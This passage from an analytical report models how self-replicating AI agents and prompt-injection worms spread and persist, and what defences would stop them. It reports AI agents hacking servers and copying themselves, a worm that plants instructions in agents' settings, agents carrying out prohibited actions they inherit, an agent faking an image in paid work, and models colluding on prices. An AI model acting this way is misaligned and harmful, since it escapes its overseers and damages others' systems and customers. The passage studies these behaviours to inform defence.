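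Births then depend on both contact and processor time. Suppose a host receives 60 cycles per unit of time and the parasite takes half of them. If an offspring takes 300 cycles to make, the parasite produces one every ten units. If a third of the grid holds suitable, uninfected hosts, one offspring in three survives, so each infection produces a new one every 30 units. The parasite persists if an infection lasts longer than 30 units on average.

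Doubling the processor time that hosts earn would help this parasite as much as doubling the number of suitable hosts. The parasite needs both a host and the processor time that host earns, so it stops replicating if either runs out, unlike a program that can either steal machines or rent them. Viruses in a chemostat likewise depend on well-fed bacteria.

### Where the comparison with money breaks down

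The experiments most strongly support the resource models' predictions about competition. An organism that needs less processor time per copy tends to displace one that needs more, and types that live on different limited resources can coexist. These results depend on how fast organisms reproduce relative to each other, so it matters little whether the scarce resource is processor time, sugar or money. The parasites' dependence on hosts also carries over, because it follows from how parasites find hosts.

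The experiments provide much less evidence about whether a population that has to pay for its own processor time would survive, because the organisms in them don't pay for theirs. In the experiments by Zaman and colleagues, each organism receives an average of 30 cycles per unit of time. If there are 100 organisms and one doubles its claim, it gets 59.4 cycles and each of the others gets 29.7. Once its descendants have replaced the others, each organism gets 30 again. Competition removes the advantage, as it does when more copies enter a market, but the average can't fall below 30 cycles, whereas the average income of agents on rented servers can fall below their costs.

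The fixed population size in the experiments by Chow and colleagues has the same effect. One type can lose to another, but low earnings can't shrink the whole population. Parasites in both Tierra and Avida do have a persistence threshold, because they die out when they can't find hosts. Ordinary organisms have no equivalent threshold for income.

These organisms also don't need income to survive. A Core War copy that shares its turns with 999 others runs at a thousandth of its normal speed, but it stays in memory until something overwrites it. If a thousand agents had to share an income of $30 per day while each owed $20 for its server, nearly all of them would soon shut down. The organisms can't go into debt, borrow, or save unused turns for later, so the experiments can't test how loans and reserves affect a lineage.

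Tierra and Avida also lack prices. The ancestor in Tierra needs 813 instructions to copy itself whether memory is nearly empty or nearly full, whereas a growing population of AI agents might push up the price of computing. An agent also has to find a provider willing to sell to it, while Avida turns earnings into processor time automatically.

The researcher also decides what the system rewards. Ray could set the slicer to favour short programs, long ones or neither. Small parasites flourished when it favoured short programs, and programs in one run grew beyond 23,000 instructions when it favoured long ones. Customer demand would affect a population of agents in a similar way, but no single person would control it, and it could change as the agents multiplied.

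A closer test would require organisms to give up processor cycles to survive. Suppose an Avida-like world supplied 75,000 cycles in total per unit of time, took 20 from each organism and removed any that had fewer than 20. Suppose also that making a copy used 300 cycles and that one organism in 60 was removed at random per unit of time. The break-even income would be 20 + 300/60 = 25 cycles per unit of time. If the budget equation is right, the population should settle near 75,000/25 = 3,000 from any reasonably large starting number, and it should die out if no organism can earn more than 24.

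## AI agents that spread by reaching other machines and agents

In 2026 several research groups tested AI agents that spread like a computer worm, by reaching machines or agents that belong to someone else. Some copied a whole language model, which can exceed 100 gigabytes. Others copied only text that changed the behaviour of an agent already running elsewhere. The two types have very different numbers of vulnerable hosts, because a model needs a powerful machine while text needs only an agent that will follow it.

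### Copying a whole model

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes tests by the research group Palisade Research in which an agent had to break into a server, install a language model and the software that runs it as an agent, and start it. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests. Earlier tests covered less of the process. For example, RepliBench, a set of tests by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, scores the steps of replication separately.

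| Model | Took full control of the server | Left a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 81% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58% | 33% |

The three Claude models were about equally good at breaking into machines, but their success rate at replicating rose from 6 to 81 percent in nine months because the later models were better at getting the copy to work. Counting compromised machines would not have shown this improvement, since Opus 4 took over all 36 of its targets but left a working copy on only two. OpenAI's models also improved, from no successes with GPT-5 to 33 percent with GPT-5.4.

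However, Claude and GPT installed Qwen3.5-122B, a model that anyone can download, rather than copies of themselves, because their developers don't release their weights. The 81 percent rate therefore applies only to the first generation. The next generation would attack with Qwen's abilities, and Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in only 19 percent of its own attempts on the same target. In later rounds, against different targets, it succeeded in 9 and 6 percent.

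These rates also leave out runs in which the model refused the task. Qwen3.5-122B refused 77 of 124 times on the first target, so it left a working copy in only 7 percent of all runs. A refusal limits growth just as a failed attempt to copy does. But someone who released such an agent on purpose could reword the instructions or retrain the model to refuse less often.

To test whether the copies could reproduce, Air and colleagues gave a single prompt to an agent running Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada. The agent installed a copy of itself on a machine in the United States, which installed one in Finland, which installed one in India. Each target had a different flaw. The three hops took 2 hours and 41 minutes in total, with no human intervention.

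The copies were replicators in the strict sense because they could make further copies. But the researchers gave each copy only one target, so it could produce at most one successor, even if every attack succeeded. Measuring R0 would require letting each copy keep attacking until someone removed it.

The targets were also easy. The researchers planted one simple flaw in each, left out the usual defences and stored login details where an intruder could find them. The prompt named the target, so the agent didn't have to search for it. Air and colleagues think finding reachable, vulnerable servers with suitable graphics processors (GPUs) is probably the main obstacle to this kind of replication outside the laboratory.

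### What unlimited targets leave out

Palisade's public simulator of this kind of spread assumes that targets never run out. If a copy attacks one suitable server per hour and succeeds a third of the time, as Qwen3.6-27B did, it makes eight new copies per day. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. If copies last that long on average, R0 is 80 and the population doubles about every two hours. With unlimited targets, there would be about 10^24 copies after a week, far more than there are computers to run them.

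Only some of the servers a copy tries will be vulnerable and have the right GPUs. If it spends an hour on every server, suitable or not, at least one in 80 must be suitable for the population to replace its losses. If it can rule out an unsuitable server in a minute, one in about 4,700 is enough. The share of suitable servers falls below these persistence thresholds as the population uses up suitable servers or administrators patch them.

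If a simulation has unlimited targets, the proportion of hosts that can still be infected never changes. The simulation can compare the speed of copying with the speed of removal, but it can't show how many hosts the population needs or when growth will slow.

### Machines that can run the model and machines that can't

Most computers lack a GPU large enough for these models. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard et al., 2026) describes a worm designed to use such computers anyway. When the worm captures a machine with a suitable GPU, it installs a language model there. Copies of the worm on other machines send prompts to that model and carry out the attacks it generates.

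The team, led from the University of Toronto, released the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 machines. On average, it took over 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4. Its longest line of descent was seven generations. Guan and colleagues state that it exploited 73.8 percent of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70 percent. The higher figure matches 23.1 out of 31.3, the average number of vulnerabilities the worm identified.

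The worm is designed to run its model on captured GPUs, but in these runs the model ran on a shared pool of GPUs, and five of the 33 machines only stood in for GPU hosts. The researchers tested copying onto real GPU machines separately, and 22 of 32 attempts succeeded. The experiments therefore show that the worm can spread through a mixed network and can install its model on a captured machine, but not that it could do both for a week using only stolen computing power.

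A worm like this persists only if each infected GPU machine leads, on average, to the infection of at least one other GPU machine. If each one supplies enough reasoning for two new infections per day and stays infected for five days on average, it supports ten infections in total.

| Share of machines with a suitable GPU | Infections per GPU machine | New GPU machines among them | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
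| 5 in 33 | 10 | 1.5 | spreads |
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 1 | no growth |
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 0.1 | dies out |

In the last row, nine out of ten GPU machines would be gone after a generation, and the other infected machines can't reason without them. An observer who counted every infected machine might miss this and conclude that the worm was spreading fast. Here it makes sense to count a GPU machine and the machines it serves as one copy, like a controller and its subagents.

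The ordinary machines still help the worm if they provide a route to GPU machines that it couldn't otherwise reach. Removing a single machine can stop the worm until it holds several GPU machines that its other copies can reach. Guan and colleagues' argument that no single removal will stop it, because its reasoning is distributed, applies only after that point. In the first row, defenders could end the outbreak by protecting just over a third of the GPU machines, even if every ordinary machine stayed vulnerable.

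Protecting a machine from the Toronto worm takes more work than protecting one from Code Red, which used one flaw. The Toronto worm devises an attack for each machine, so fixing one weakness may not keep it out. Suppose every GPU machine has three usable weaknesses, and administrators fix each one independently of the others. To protect a third of the machines completely, they would have to fix each weakness on 69 percent of all the machines.

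The worm also read published security notices and used them to exploit three vulnerabilities that became public after its model's training had ended. A fully patched machine can therefore become vulnerable again when someone discloses another flaw, so the SIR model's assumption of permanent immunity fits this worm less well than it fits Code Red.

### Smaller models on household devices

A model small enough to run on ordinary devices would not need GPU machines. Anthropic tested this with internet-connected devices such as smart ovens and off-brand Android TV boxes, which are often poorly secured. It published the results on 12 October 2026, and a Reuters report on them appeared in The Straits Times as *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*.

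Models with fewer than 30 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) could complete the individual steps of replication but struggled to complete the whole sequence. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole sequence in simplified tests that left out some of the security steps. Anthropic warned that small models could replicate autonomously by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate.

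The Reuters report doesn't estimate how fast the agents spread compared with how fast they are removed. Anthropic expects such agents to replicate slowly, but a slow replicator can persist if its hosts stay infected long enough. If each infected TV box took 20 days to infect another, the number of infected boxes would still grow as long as infections lasted more than 20 days on average. Whether the agents persist therefore depends heavily on how often people reset a device that still seems to work.

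### Copying an instruction

An agent can also spread its behaviour to agents that are already running. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested this on OpenClaw, a program people install to run their own AI agents. OpenClaw had more than 40,000 active installations, and its agents can talk to people and each other on messaging services.

AgentWorm is a set of written instructions that persuade an agent to save them in its own settings. Once saved, they direct the agent to pass them on to other agents it meets. The number of agents stays the same, but more of them follow the instructions. Each agent's owner already pays for its computing, so the worm has no running costs to cover.

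In 2,250 trials on isolated test systems, 63 percent succeeded. The rate ranged from 40 percent for agents using the model Kimi-K2.5 to 84 percent for Minimax-M2.5. The most reliable route was an add-on from a public marketplace, which succeeded in 82 percent of trials, compared with 55 percent for a direct message and 51 percent for a web page.

Instructions sent by direct message also became vaguer and less authoritative as they spread, because each agent had to write them out again. In chains of up to five hops, 74 percent of hops succeeded by direct message and 96 percent by add-on, which delivers the same file every time. For a worm that spreads by direct message, the success rate on the first hop therefore overstates how well later copies reproduce.

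The instructions can still spread when their harmful part is blocked. When Zhang and colleagues restricted the commands that agents could run, the worm's commands always failed, but 70 percent of the agents still passed the instructions on. Running all of an agent's tools in a sandbox, a sealed environment that discards changes to its settings, stopped the worm completely. None of the 82 public configuration files that the researchers could read enabled this protection.

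### AgentWorm's reproduction number

Zhang and colleagues project the worm's spread with an SIS model, because a cleaned agent can catch it again. Time runs in "interaction cycles", and in each cycle an infected agent contacts five others. If *a* is the share of attempts that succeed and γ is the share of infected agents cleaned per cycle, the model uses

b = ln(1 + 5a) and δ = −ln(1 − γ)

The logarithms convert changes per cycle into continuous rates. For Kimi-K2.5, *a* is 0.40, so b is 1.10 per cycle. If owners clean 5 percent of infected agents per cycle, δ is 0.051 and R0 = b/δ is 21. The endemic level, 1 − 1/R0, is then 95 percent.

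| Model used by the agents | Success rate | New infections per cycle | R0 (5% cleaned) | Endemic level (5% cleaned) | Endemic level (50% cleaned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 84% | 4.2 | 32 | 97% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 78% | 3.9 | 31 | 97% | 56% |
| GLM-5, Nemotron-3 | 56% | 2.8 | 26 | 96% | 48% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 40% | 2.0 | 21 | 95% | 37% |

These recalculated values agree with the ranges in the paper. The paper is less consistent about what it calls R0. Its graphs and parts of its text use the name for the number of new infections per cycle, from 2.0 to 4.2, which leaves out how long an infection lasts. If each agent contacts only one other per cycle, at the average success rate and with 5 percent cleaned per cycle, the paper's formula gives an R0 of 9.5 and an endemic level of 90 percent. The number of new infections per cycle is only 0.63 in this case, which would wrongly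 suggest that the worm will die out if it were read as R0.

The paper also gives two different times for the worm to saturate a population of Minimax-M2.5 agents, about five cycles in one place and seven to eight in another. The longer time is correct. In the model, a worm that starts in one of 40,000 agents has infected only 7 percent of them after five cycles and comes close to the endemic level after about eight.

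The success rate understates how often the worm spreads, because a trial counts as a success only if the worm's harmful commands also ran, which spreading doesn't require. Kimi-K2.5 agents passed on the instructions in 55 percent of trials, but only 40 percent counted as successes. With the higher rate, R0 rises from 21 to 26.

Assuming that agents keep meeting new agents could cause a much larger error. With 5 percent cleaned per cycle, an infection lasts about 20 cycles, during which the infected agent makes 100 contacts. If these are all with the same five agents in one chat group, it can cause at most five infections unless some of those agents are cleaned and reinfected. Its R0 is then at most 5, not 21 or 32. The paper's projection for 40,000 agents needs data on which agents talk to each other.

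Zhang and colleagues conclude that frequent cleaning alone can't prevent a large outbreak. In their model, this is true at the cleaning rates they tried, but cleaning more than 67 percent of infected agents per cycle would end an outbreak among Kimi-K2.5 agents, and cleaning more than 81 percent would end one among Minimax-M2.5 agents. How practical those rates are depends on how long a cycle lasts.

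The endemic levels under fast cleaning also depend on the conversion to continuous rates. A model could instead move one cycle at a time, let several infected agents approach the same target, and clean only agents infected before the cycle began. In that model, cleaning half of those agents per cycle leaves 58 to 65 percent of all agents infected, compared with 37 to 58 percent in the paper.

In this model, the share of agents that would need a sandbox to prevent an outbreak equals the endemic level. That share is at least 95 percent when cleaning is slow but only 37 to 58 percent when half of the infected agents are cleaned per cycle, so sandboxes and cleaning work much better together.

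### Harmful work passed between sessions

AgentWorm needs an attacker to write its instructions. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) considers harmful behaviour that starts by accident. An agent working on an ordinary task might decide to break a rule, and other agents might then read its plan and continue it.

Their model counts agent sessions, the separate conversations in which an agent works. A session is susceptible at first, becomes exposed when it receives a harmful plan and becomes infected if it acts on the plan or passes it on. It recovers when the agent corrects itself or someone resets the session, but it can be infected again. If an infected session hands its work to *d* others before it recovers, and each adopts the plan with probability *q*, then

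R0 = dq

Suppose each infected session hands its work to two others and 40 percent of the recipients adopt the plan. R0 is then 0.8, so every outbreak eventually ends, but an accidental first case leads to five infected sessions on average, including itself. Halving the time before a reset would halve *d* and reduce that average to about 1.7.

Wu and colleagues tested how readily agents adopt a harmful plan by giving them half-finished work in 20 scenarios. The work ended just before a prohibited action, and the only new instruction was to continue. Across the four main model set-ups, agents carried out the action in 40 to 95 percent of scenarios, compared with 0 to 5 percent when they had an ordinary task. They were also more likely to do it than when asked directly. One DeepSeek model complied with 40 percent of direct requests but carried out the action in 85 percent of scenarios when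 it inherited the work.

The amount of work an agent inherited also mattered. When the researchers cut the inherited work short, the same DeepSeek model never carried out the harmful action, even if three quarters of it remained. In most of those cases the model did nothing useful either, so the lack of harmful action was not a sign of recovery.

If *q* were equal to these adoption rates, an infected session would need to reach 2.5 others at the lower rate, or just over one at the higher rate, for the behaviour to keep spreading. Wu and colleagues warn against estimating R0 from their results this way. They did not measure how often sessions pass on their work or how quickly they recover. An agent may also carry out a harmful action and never pass the plan on, or pass it on without acting, like the AgentWorm agents whose commands failed.

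The researchers did find that supposedly separate sessions can have a way to communicate. In one widely available testing set-up, two agents' environments shared a network by default, and the researchers could send information from one to the other. Switching off the receiver's network access blocked the transfer. The researchers supplied the address themselves, however, so the test does not show that an agent would find the connection.

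Contagion is hard to identify after an incident. Wu and colleagues cite an investigation by METR and Redwood, two AI safety organisations, into an attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. Some may have joined because of what they read on the board, but agents with similar tasks could also have arrived at the same strategy independently. To estimate *q*, investigators would need to know which messages each agent read before joining, and how many agents read the same messages but did not join.

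## AI agents that pay for their own computing

An agent that rents its server needs customers instead of vulnerable machines. In 2026 developers released agents that hold their own money, and some have published their earnings and spending. Researchers have also tested how well agents do freelance work and run small shops. The results give rough values for some terms of the budget equation, in which a population persists only if each copy earns more than its running cost plus its share of the cost of replacing lost copies.

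### Automaton

In February 2026 the engineer Sigil Wen announced Automaton, an open-source program for agents that are supposed to earn the money they need to run. Conway Research's *Automaton* describes an agent that creates a cryptocurrency wallet when someone starts it, then begins to carry out its creator's written instructions. The agent rents a server and access to models such as Claude and GPT from Conway Cloud, a service that takes payment in stablecoins (cryptocurrency tied to an ordinary currency) and requires no human account.

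When the agent has enough credit, it uses a leading model. As its balance falls, it switches to a cheaper model and drops nonessential tasks. If the balance keeps falling, it does as little as possible while it looks for income, and it stops when the balance reaches zero.

These survival tiers lower the running cost *c* when money is short, which the budget equation leaves out. Suppose an agent earns $15 per day and spends $18 on its model and $2 on its server, so it loses $5 per day. If it moves to a model that costs 90 percent less, its running cost falls to $3.80 per day. It would then have a surplus of $1.20 per day even if its work got worse and it earned only $5.

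That agent can pay its own bills indefinitely, but starting a copy costs $200 and the agent lasts an average of 30 days before it is removed, so it pays for only 0.18 copies on average.

An automaton that has saved enough money can start a new server for a child automaton, put money in its wallet and write its instructions. The child can later do the same. If the parent earned that money, this would be resource-purchased reproduction in the full sense.

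Each child also inherits three rules that forbid harm, fraud and deception, and require the agent to shut down rather than break the first rule. Conway Research states that an automaton can't edit these rules, although it can edit most of its own code. But because the code is open, anyone may change the rules and publish the new version. If fraud pays better than honest work, a version without the rules would earn more.

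### What the founder claimed

The project's website announced that the first automaton was already running and earning, according to Banyan Hill's *The Internet Is Being Rebuilt for Machines*. TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026) summarises an interview in which Wen said that thousands of automatons were running. He was vague about which made money and how, saying that an agent with a profitable method wouldn't advertise it. The cryptocurrency exchange MEXC reported more than 18,000 registered agents within days of the launch.

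None of this measures income. A registration shows that somebody started an agent, but most of the agents could have stopped a day later. Nobody seems to have published an independent count of automatons that earned enough to pay for their own computing.

Wen's account suggests that he was paying for much of the activity, which in the model's terms means that the founder's money was funding the population's growth. He said that he loaded server credits $1,000 at a time, that agents used them up within minutes, and that he had reached the limit on his personal credit cards. Divided among 18,000 agents, $1,000 is less than six cents each, so the credits could have run out that fast whether or not any agent had a customer.

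A researcher might get a better count by following payments into and out of automatons' wallets, much as Huang and colleagues followed bitcoin from infected computers. Automatons register their identities on Base, a public blockchain, which would make this tracing possible. It would be hard to tell customers from creators, though, because a creator who tops up an agent from a second wallet looks like a buyer.

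### Agents that publish their accounts

The most detailed ledger is in samiopenlife's *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, which covers an agent that had run for 79 days on a budget of $30 per day. The agent earned all $50 from one job in the second week, building a bot for a client. Its income averaged 63 cents per day, about a forty-seventh of its spending.

The $2,370 is 79 times $30, so it is probably the daily budget multiplied by the number of days, not the sum of actual bills. The agent might also have been able to run on less, but it would have lost money even if it had cut its costs by 97 percent.

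Its account of why the income stopped is more useful than the totals. Two publishing sites, dev.to and Zenn, closed the agent's accounts without giving a reason. A third limited how often it could post. One marketplace for agents rejected every bid it made, and it never got a job through another. All five routes failed within 40 days. Only some of these failures were due to a lack of ability, and it isn't clear that a more capable model would have kept the dev.to and Zenn accounts open.

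A second agent, Fortune Cat, runs on Conway Cloud. Tiphis's *Surviving as an AI Agent* reports a balance of $7.61 after more than 230 hours. It lists articles on dev.to as the agent's main source of income but gives no figure for their earnings. It also warns that dev.to bans anyone who posts more than two articles a day. At that limit, the agent would need an average of $15 in tips per article to earn $30 a day.

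Fortune Cat reports that it started 371 child agents, nearly 40 per day, none of which is still running. They were short-lived workers, each with a task of four hours at most, and nothing in the account suggests that any of them earned money or started another agent. They are closer to a controller's subagents, which don't count as copies, so the daily rate is a poor measure of replication.

There is also a story that an agent running on OpenClaw bought a server and model credits for a "child". Even if true, it shows only that an agent can make the purchases, not that the parent earned the money or that the child could earn any.

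A person may have written or steered any of these accounts, which weakens them as evidence. One small payment, however, has a human witness. In *I Paid an AI Agent $8 to Write About its 'Life'* (2026), the podcast host Conor Bronsdon describes an email he received in September 2026 from Sarah Kelly, an agent on the platform iLands that was looking for paid writing work. He paid $5 for an article about what it costs to be an agent and $3 more for an extended version.

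According to the article, a day of activity costs between a few hundred and a few thousand iLands credits, at about 1,000 credits to the dollar. If a quiet day costs 500 credits and a busy one 3,000, Bronsdon's $8 would pay for 16 quiet days or fewer than three busy ones, assuming the platform took no cut. These are the platform's prices, which may be higher or lower than what the computing costs iLands.

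An iLands agent that runs out of credit goes to sleep but keeps its memory, and a later payment wakes it. It doesn't count as a copy while asleep, because it can't found new agents. Waking it incurs no founding cost, so waking sleepers can add to the population more cheaply than founding new children.

Bronsdon became interested because a philosopher's post about a similar email had reached more than a million people. He was buying a novelty, and that kind of demand couldn't support many agents. The hundredth such email will probably sell less than the first. Another agent, Carl, was already offering to compose music for Bronsdon's podcast for $25.

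In the highest-earning case in these reports, cited by Qu and colleagues, an agent published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 within a week. That is about ten cents a post, or $29 per day. The $200 is revenue before costs, and a week is too short to tell whether the platform would have kept paying for posts at that rate.

### Freelance work

Controlled tests avoid the problem of who is really behind an account. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test using real freelance projects, such as floor plans, animations and data analysis. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes 240 projects from 358 freelancers on Upwork. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with a paid professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work.

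When the test came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. By July 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1 percent, which was calculated before evaluators had scored every project.

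The Center for AI Safety limited what each agent could spend per project. The average project was worth $632.60, so the scores can be converted into a rough income. The calculation below assumes that an agent is equally likely to succeed on cheap and expensive projects.

| Model | Success rate | Average income per attempt | Spending limit per attempt | Result if it spends the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
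| Fable 5 | 15.8% | $100 | $150 | loses $50 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $53 | $50 | gains $3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $40 | $50 | loses $10 |

Fable 5 does the best work of any model in the table but is the least profitable. If it spent the full $150 on every project, it would have to succeed on 24 percent of them to break even. Its finances may be better than they appear in the table, because the Center chose spending limits that most projects would not reach. Fable 5 would make money if it spent less than $100 per project on average.

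The prices matter at least as much. A few expensive projects raise the average, and the median project was worth only $200. If every project paid that, Fable 5 would earn $32 per attempt and Opus 4.8 about $17, and neither would get near its limit. The Center found that models were no less successful on projects that had taken people longer. This somewhat supports the assumption about expensive projects, since longer jobs usually cost more.

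An agent could also improve its results by taking only the jobs it does well. Successes in the early tests were concentrated in a few kinds of work, including sound effects, logos and written reports. An agent that succeeded on half of the $200 jobs it accepted would earn $100 per attempt, as much as Fable 5 earns in the table, from jobs that pay far less.

To be selective, though, an agent has to assess whether its work is good enough, which turned out to be hard. The Center built an automated judge to replace the human evaluators, calibrated it on older models and tried it on newer ones. The judge accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while the human evaluators accepted 6.25 percent. An agent that relied on such a judge would predict earnings of $113 per attempt but receive $40. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that its 3D model didn't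 contain, and a judge would have had to open the 3D model to notice.

The test also gives the agent its jobs and excludes work that requires talking to clients. A self-funding agent would have to find clients, persuade them to hire it and get them to pay. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect scores on this kind of test to rise with real usefulness, but think the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI can do a whole job. In Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), six newer models attempted real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

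This standard is too strict in one way for a self-funding agent, which needs only some customers who will accept its work at some price. Bronsdon, for example, paid for an article and then sent it back with edits.

### Counting costs as well as revenue

Qu and colleagues complain that no comprehensive test measures an agent's revenue and costs together. The Remote Labor Index has a measure called "cost savings" that might seem to fill this gap. It gives the percentage saved on each project an agent completes, compared with the human's price, and counts failed projects as zero savings.

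The total therefore leaves out the money spent on failures. An agent that spends $50 on each of ten $200 projects and succeeds on one has spent $500 to earn $200, yet its cost savings come to 7.5 percent. Leaving out failures is reasonable for a client who pays only for good work, but an agent also has to pay for its failed attempts.

Tests in which agents run a shop come closer. In Vending-Bench 2, by the company Andon Labs, a model manages a simulated vending machine for a year and is scored on the money it has left. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* lists dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds among the difficulties. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* adds that each model starts with $500, pays $2 per day for the machine's spot and goes bankrupt if it misses ten days' payments.

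The agent's instructions also set a price of $100 per million tokens of output (a token is a short piece of text). A year-long run uses 60 to 100 million tokens, which cost $6,000 to $10,000, or $16 to $27 per day, at least eight times the daily rent.

In August 2026 Andon Labs reported on a version of the vending simulation in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines on the same street. Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). If it also began with $500, it gained about $29 per day. If token costs had already been deducted, the agent could have bought a $200 copy every week. If they had not, they would use up most of the gain.

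The competition also put pressure on prices, as the shared-demand model predicts. The three models could email each other, and they began to coordinate prices once they learned they were competitors. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in most of its runs, according to the news tracker Distill Intelligence, and still did poorly. A cartel could keep income per copy above the break-even level, but these cartels had trouble holding together even with only a few members.

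A simulated customer can't close an account or trick an agent in a way the designers didn't think of. Andon Labs and Anthropic also let a model run a real shop. According to IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026), the shop lost money in its first phase, partly because customers talked the model into discounts. Business improved in the second phase, but the shop had received a newer model, new instructions, extra tools and additional roles all at once, so nobody can say which of them helped.

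Another Andon Labs agent, Mona, reached 44,000 Swedish kronor in sales from physical retail, according to Distill Intelligence. That money has to cover stock and premises before any is left for computing.

### Starting copies and losing them

The smallest credit purchase on Conway Cloud is $5, according to Conway Research's release notes. A working child needs at least that much, but $5 is a poor estimate of what it costs to found one. A child that spends $20 per day would use it up in six hours. Even in the cheap mode described earlier, at $3.80 per day, it would have 32 hours to find its first customer. The samiopenlife agent took more than a week to find one. A child that spent $30 per day and needed ten days to find a customer would need a $300 reserve. Fortune Cat likewise warns that children die early when their parent gives them too little.

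Ordinary cloud companies often check their customers' identities. In April 2025, the UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench found that the five models it tested could rent servers from cloud providers but struggled with identity checks. The best of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed more than half the time on 15 of the benchmark's 20 groups of tasks, and on nine of the 20 when given the hardest versions.

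In these figures, a model passes if it succeeds at least once in ten attempts, so a model that succeeds on only 7 percent of attempts would pass more often than not. Ten attempts may be reasonable for configuring a server, but a real provider could block an applicant after the first failed identity check.

Models have since improved. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the Institute reported a 60 percent success rate on its self-replication tests, up from 5 percent in 2023. These were simplified tests of separate steps, and an agent outside the laboratory would have to complete the steps in order without anyone noticing. The tests also measure whether an agent can get through a check but not how much it costs to do so, which the budget equation requires.

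Agents can avoid some checks by choosing other sellers. Conway Cloud deals directly with wallets, and Qu and colleagues name services such as OpenRouter that sell access to models for cryptocurrency. According to Cryptoast's *Un agent IA autonome qui « finance sa propre existence » avec x402 ?*, the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin objected that Wen's "sovereign" agents still depend on models run by centralised companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. This dependence could also make the agents easier to remove, because a cloud or model company that serves a thousand automatons could stop all of them on the same day.

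Nobody has measured how often providers remove such agents. The samiopenlife agent lost two publishing accounts in 40 days, but this reduced its income without shutting down its server. Its 79 days of operation are weak evidence about the removal rate. If providers removed agents after 30 days on average, 7 percent would still last 79 days, and only agents that last that long can report it.

The values below come from different agents, so they can't simply be combined in one equation. The agent that can earn $100 from a freelance project may spend more than that completing it, and the agent that runs on a few dollars a day has only one confirmed outside customer.

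| Term | Best current evidence | Still unmeasured |
|---|---|---|
| Income per copy (r) | 63 cents per day in samiopenlife's ledger; about $100 per project for Fable 5 when someone supplies the work | typical earnings of agents that must find their own customers |
| Running cost (c) | roughly 50 cents to $3 per day on iLands; a $30 daily budget for samiopenlife; up to $150 per freelance project | the cheapest agent that can keep earning |
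| Founding cost (k) | at least $5 on Conway Cloud | the reserve a child needs, and the cost of passing identity checks |
| Removal rate (δ) | no estimate; two lost publishing accounts in one ledger | how long copies last before a provider removes them |
| Copies bought with earnings | no confirmed case | how many children go on to fund children of their own |

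## Populations that must exceed a critical size to grow

In most of the models so far, extra copies either don't affect each other or hinder each other by using up hosts or customers. Some populations instead do better when they are larger, and a few can't grow at all below a certain size.

### The Allee effect

The ecologist Warder Clyde Allee studied animals that benefit from company. In 1932 he and Bowen found that goldfish exposed to toxic colloidal silver survived longer in a group than alone. Ecologists named the general pattern after him. *What is the Allee effect?* (Stephens, Sutherland and Freckleton, 1999) defines it as a positive relationship between any part of an individual's fitness and the number or density of its own species.

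This definition includes benefits too small to determine whether a population grows or shrinks. Fish that protect each other from poison may also compete for food, and the competition may harm them more than the protection helps. Ecologists use the term *demographic Allee effect* when the overall per-copy growth rate g rises with population size. The effect is weak if g stays positive in small populations, and strong if g is negative below some critical size.

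A population with a strong Allee effect needs both good conditions and a minimum number of members to grow. A worm, by contrast, can spread from a single machine when hosts are plentiful enough. Under a strong Allee effect, 50 copies might die out where 500 would multiply. An R0 calculated for a single copy would be below one, which would wrongly imply that the population could never grow.

Demographic Allee effects are hard to find in nature. ConservationBytes' *The elusive Allee effect* (2010) discusses a study by Gregory and colleagues, which found only limited evidence of these effects across many species, possibly because populations below their critical size tend to disappear before anyone counts them.

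### Agents that attack together

Crawley and Tanaka apply the idea to AI agents that break into computers to run more agents. In their simplest case, every agent makes its own attempt, which takes a time τ and succeeds with probability *q*. A success adds κ agents on average, and a fraction μ of the population disappears during each attempt. Then

τ dN/dt = N(κq − μ)

In the earlier notation, *b* is κq/τ and δ is μ/τ. A population of any size grows when κq exceeds μ, because doubling the number of agents doubles both additions and losses.

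In the collaborative case, all N agents work on one attempt, which succeeds with probability p(N). A success adds κ agents for every existing member, so

τ dN/dt = N[κp(N) − μ]

The population grows when p(N) exceeds μ/κ, the critical success probability p_crit. If p(N) rises with N, a population can be too small for p(N) to reach p_crit.

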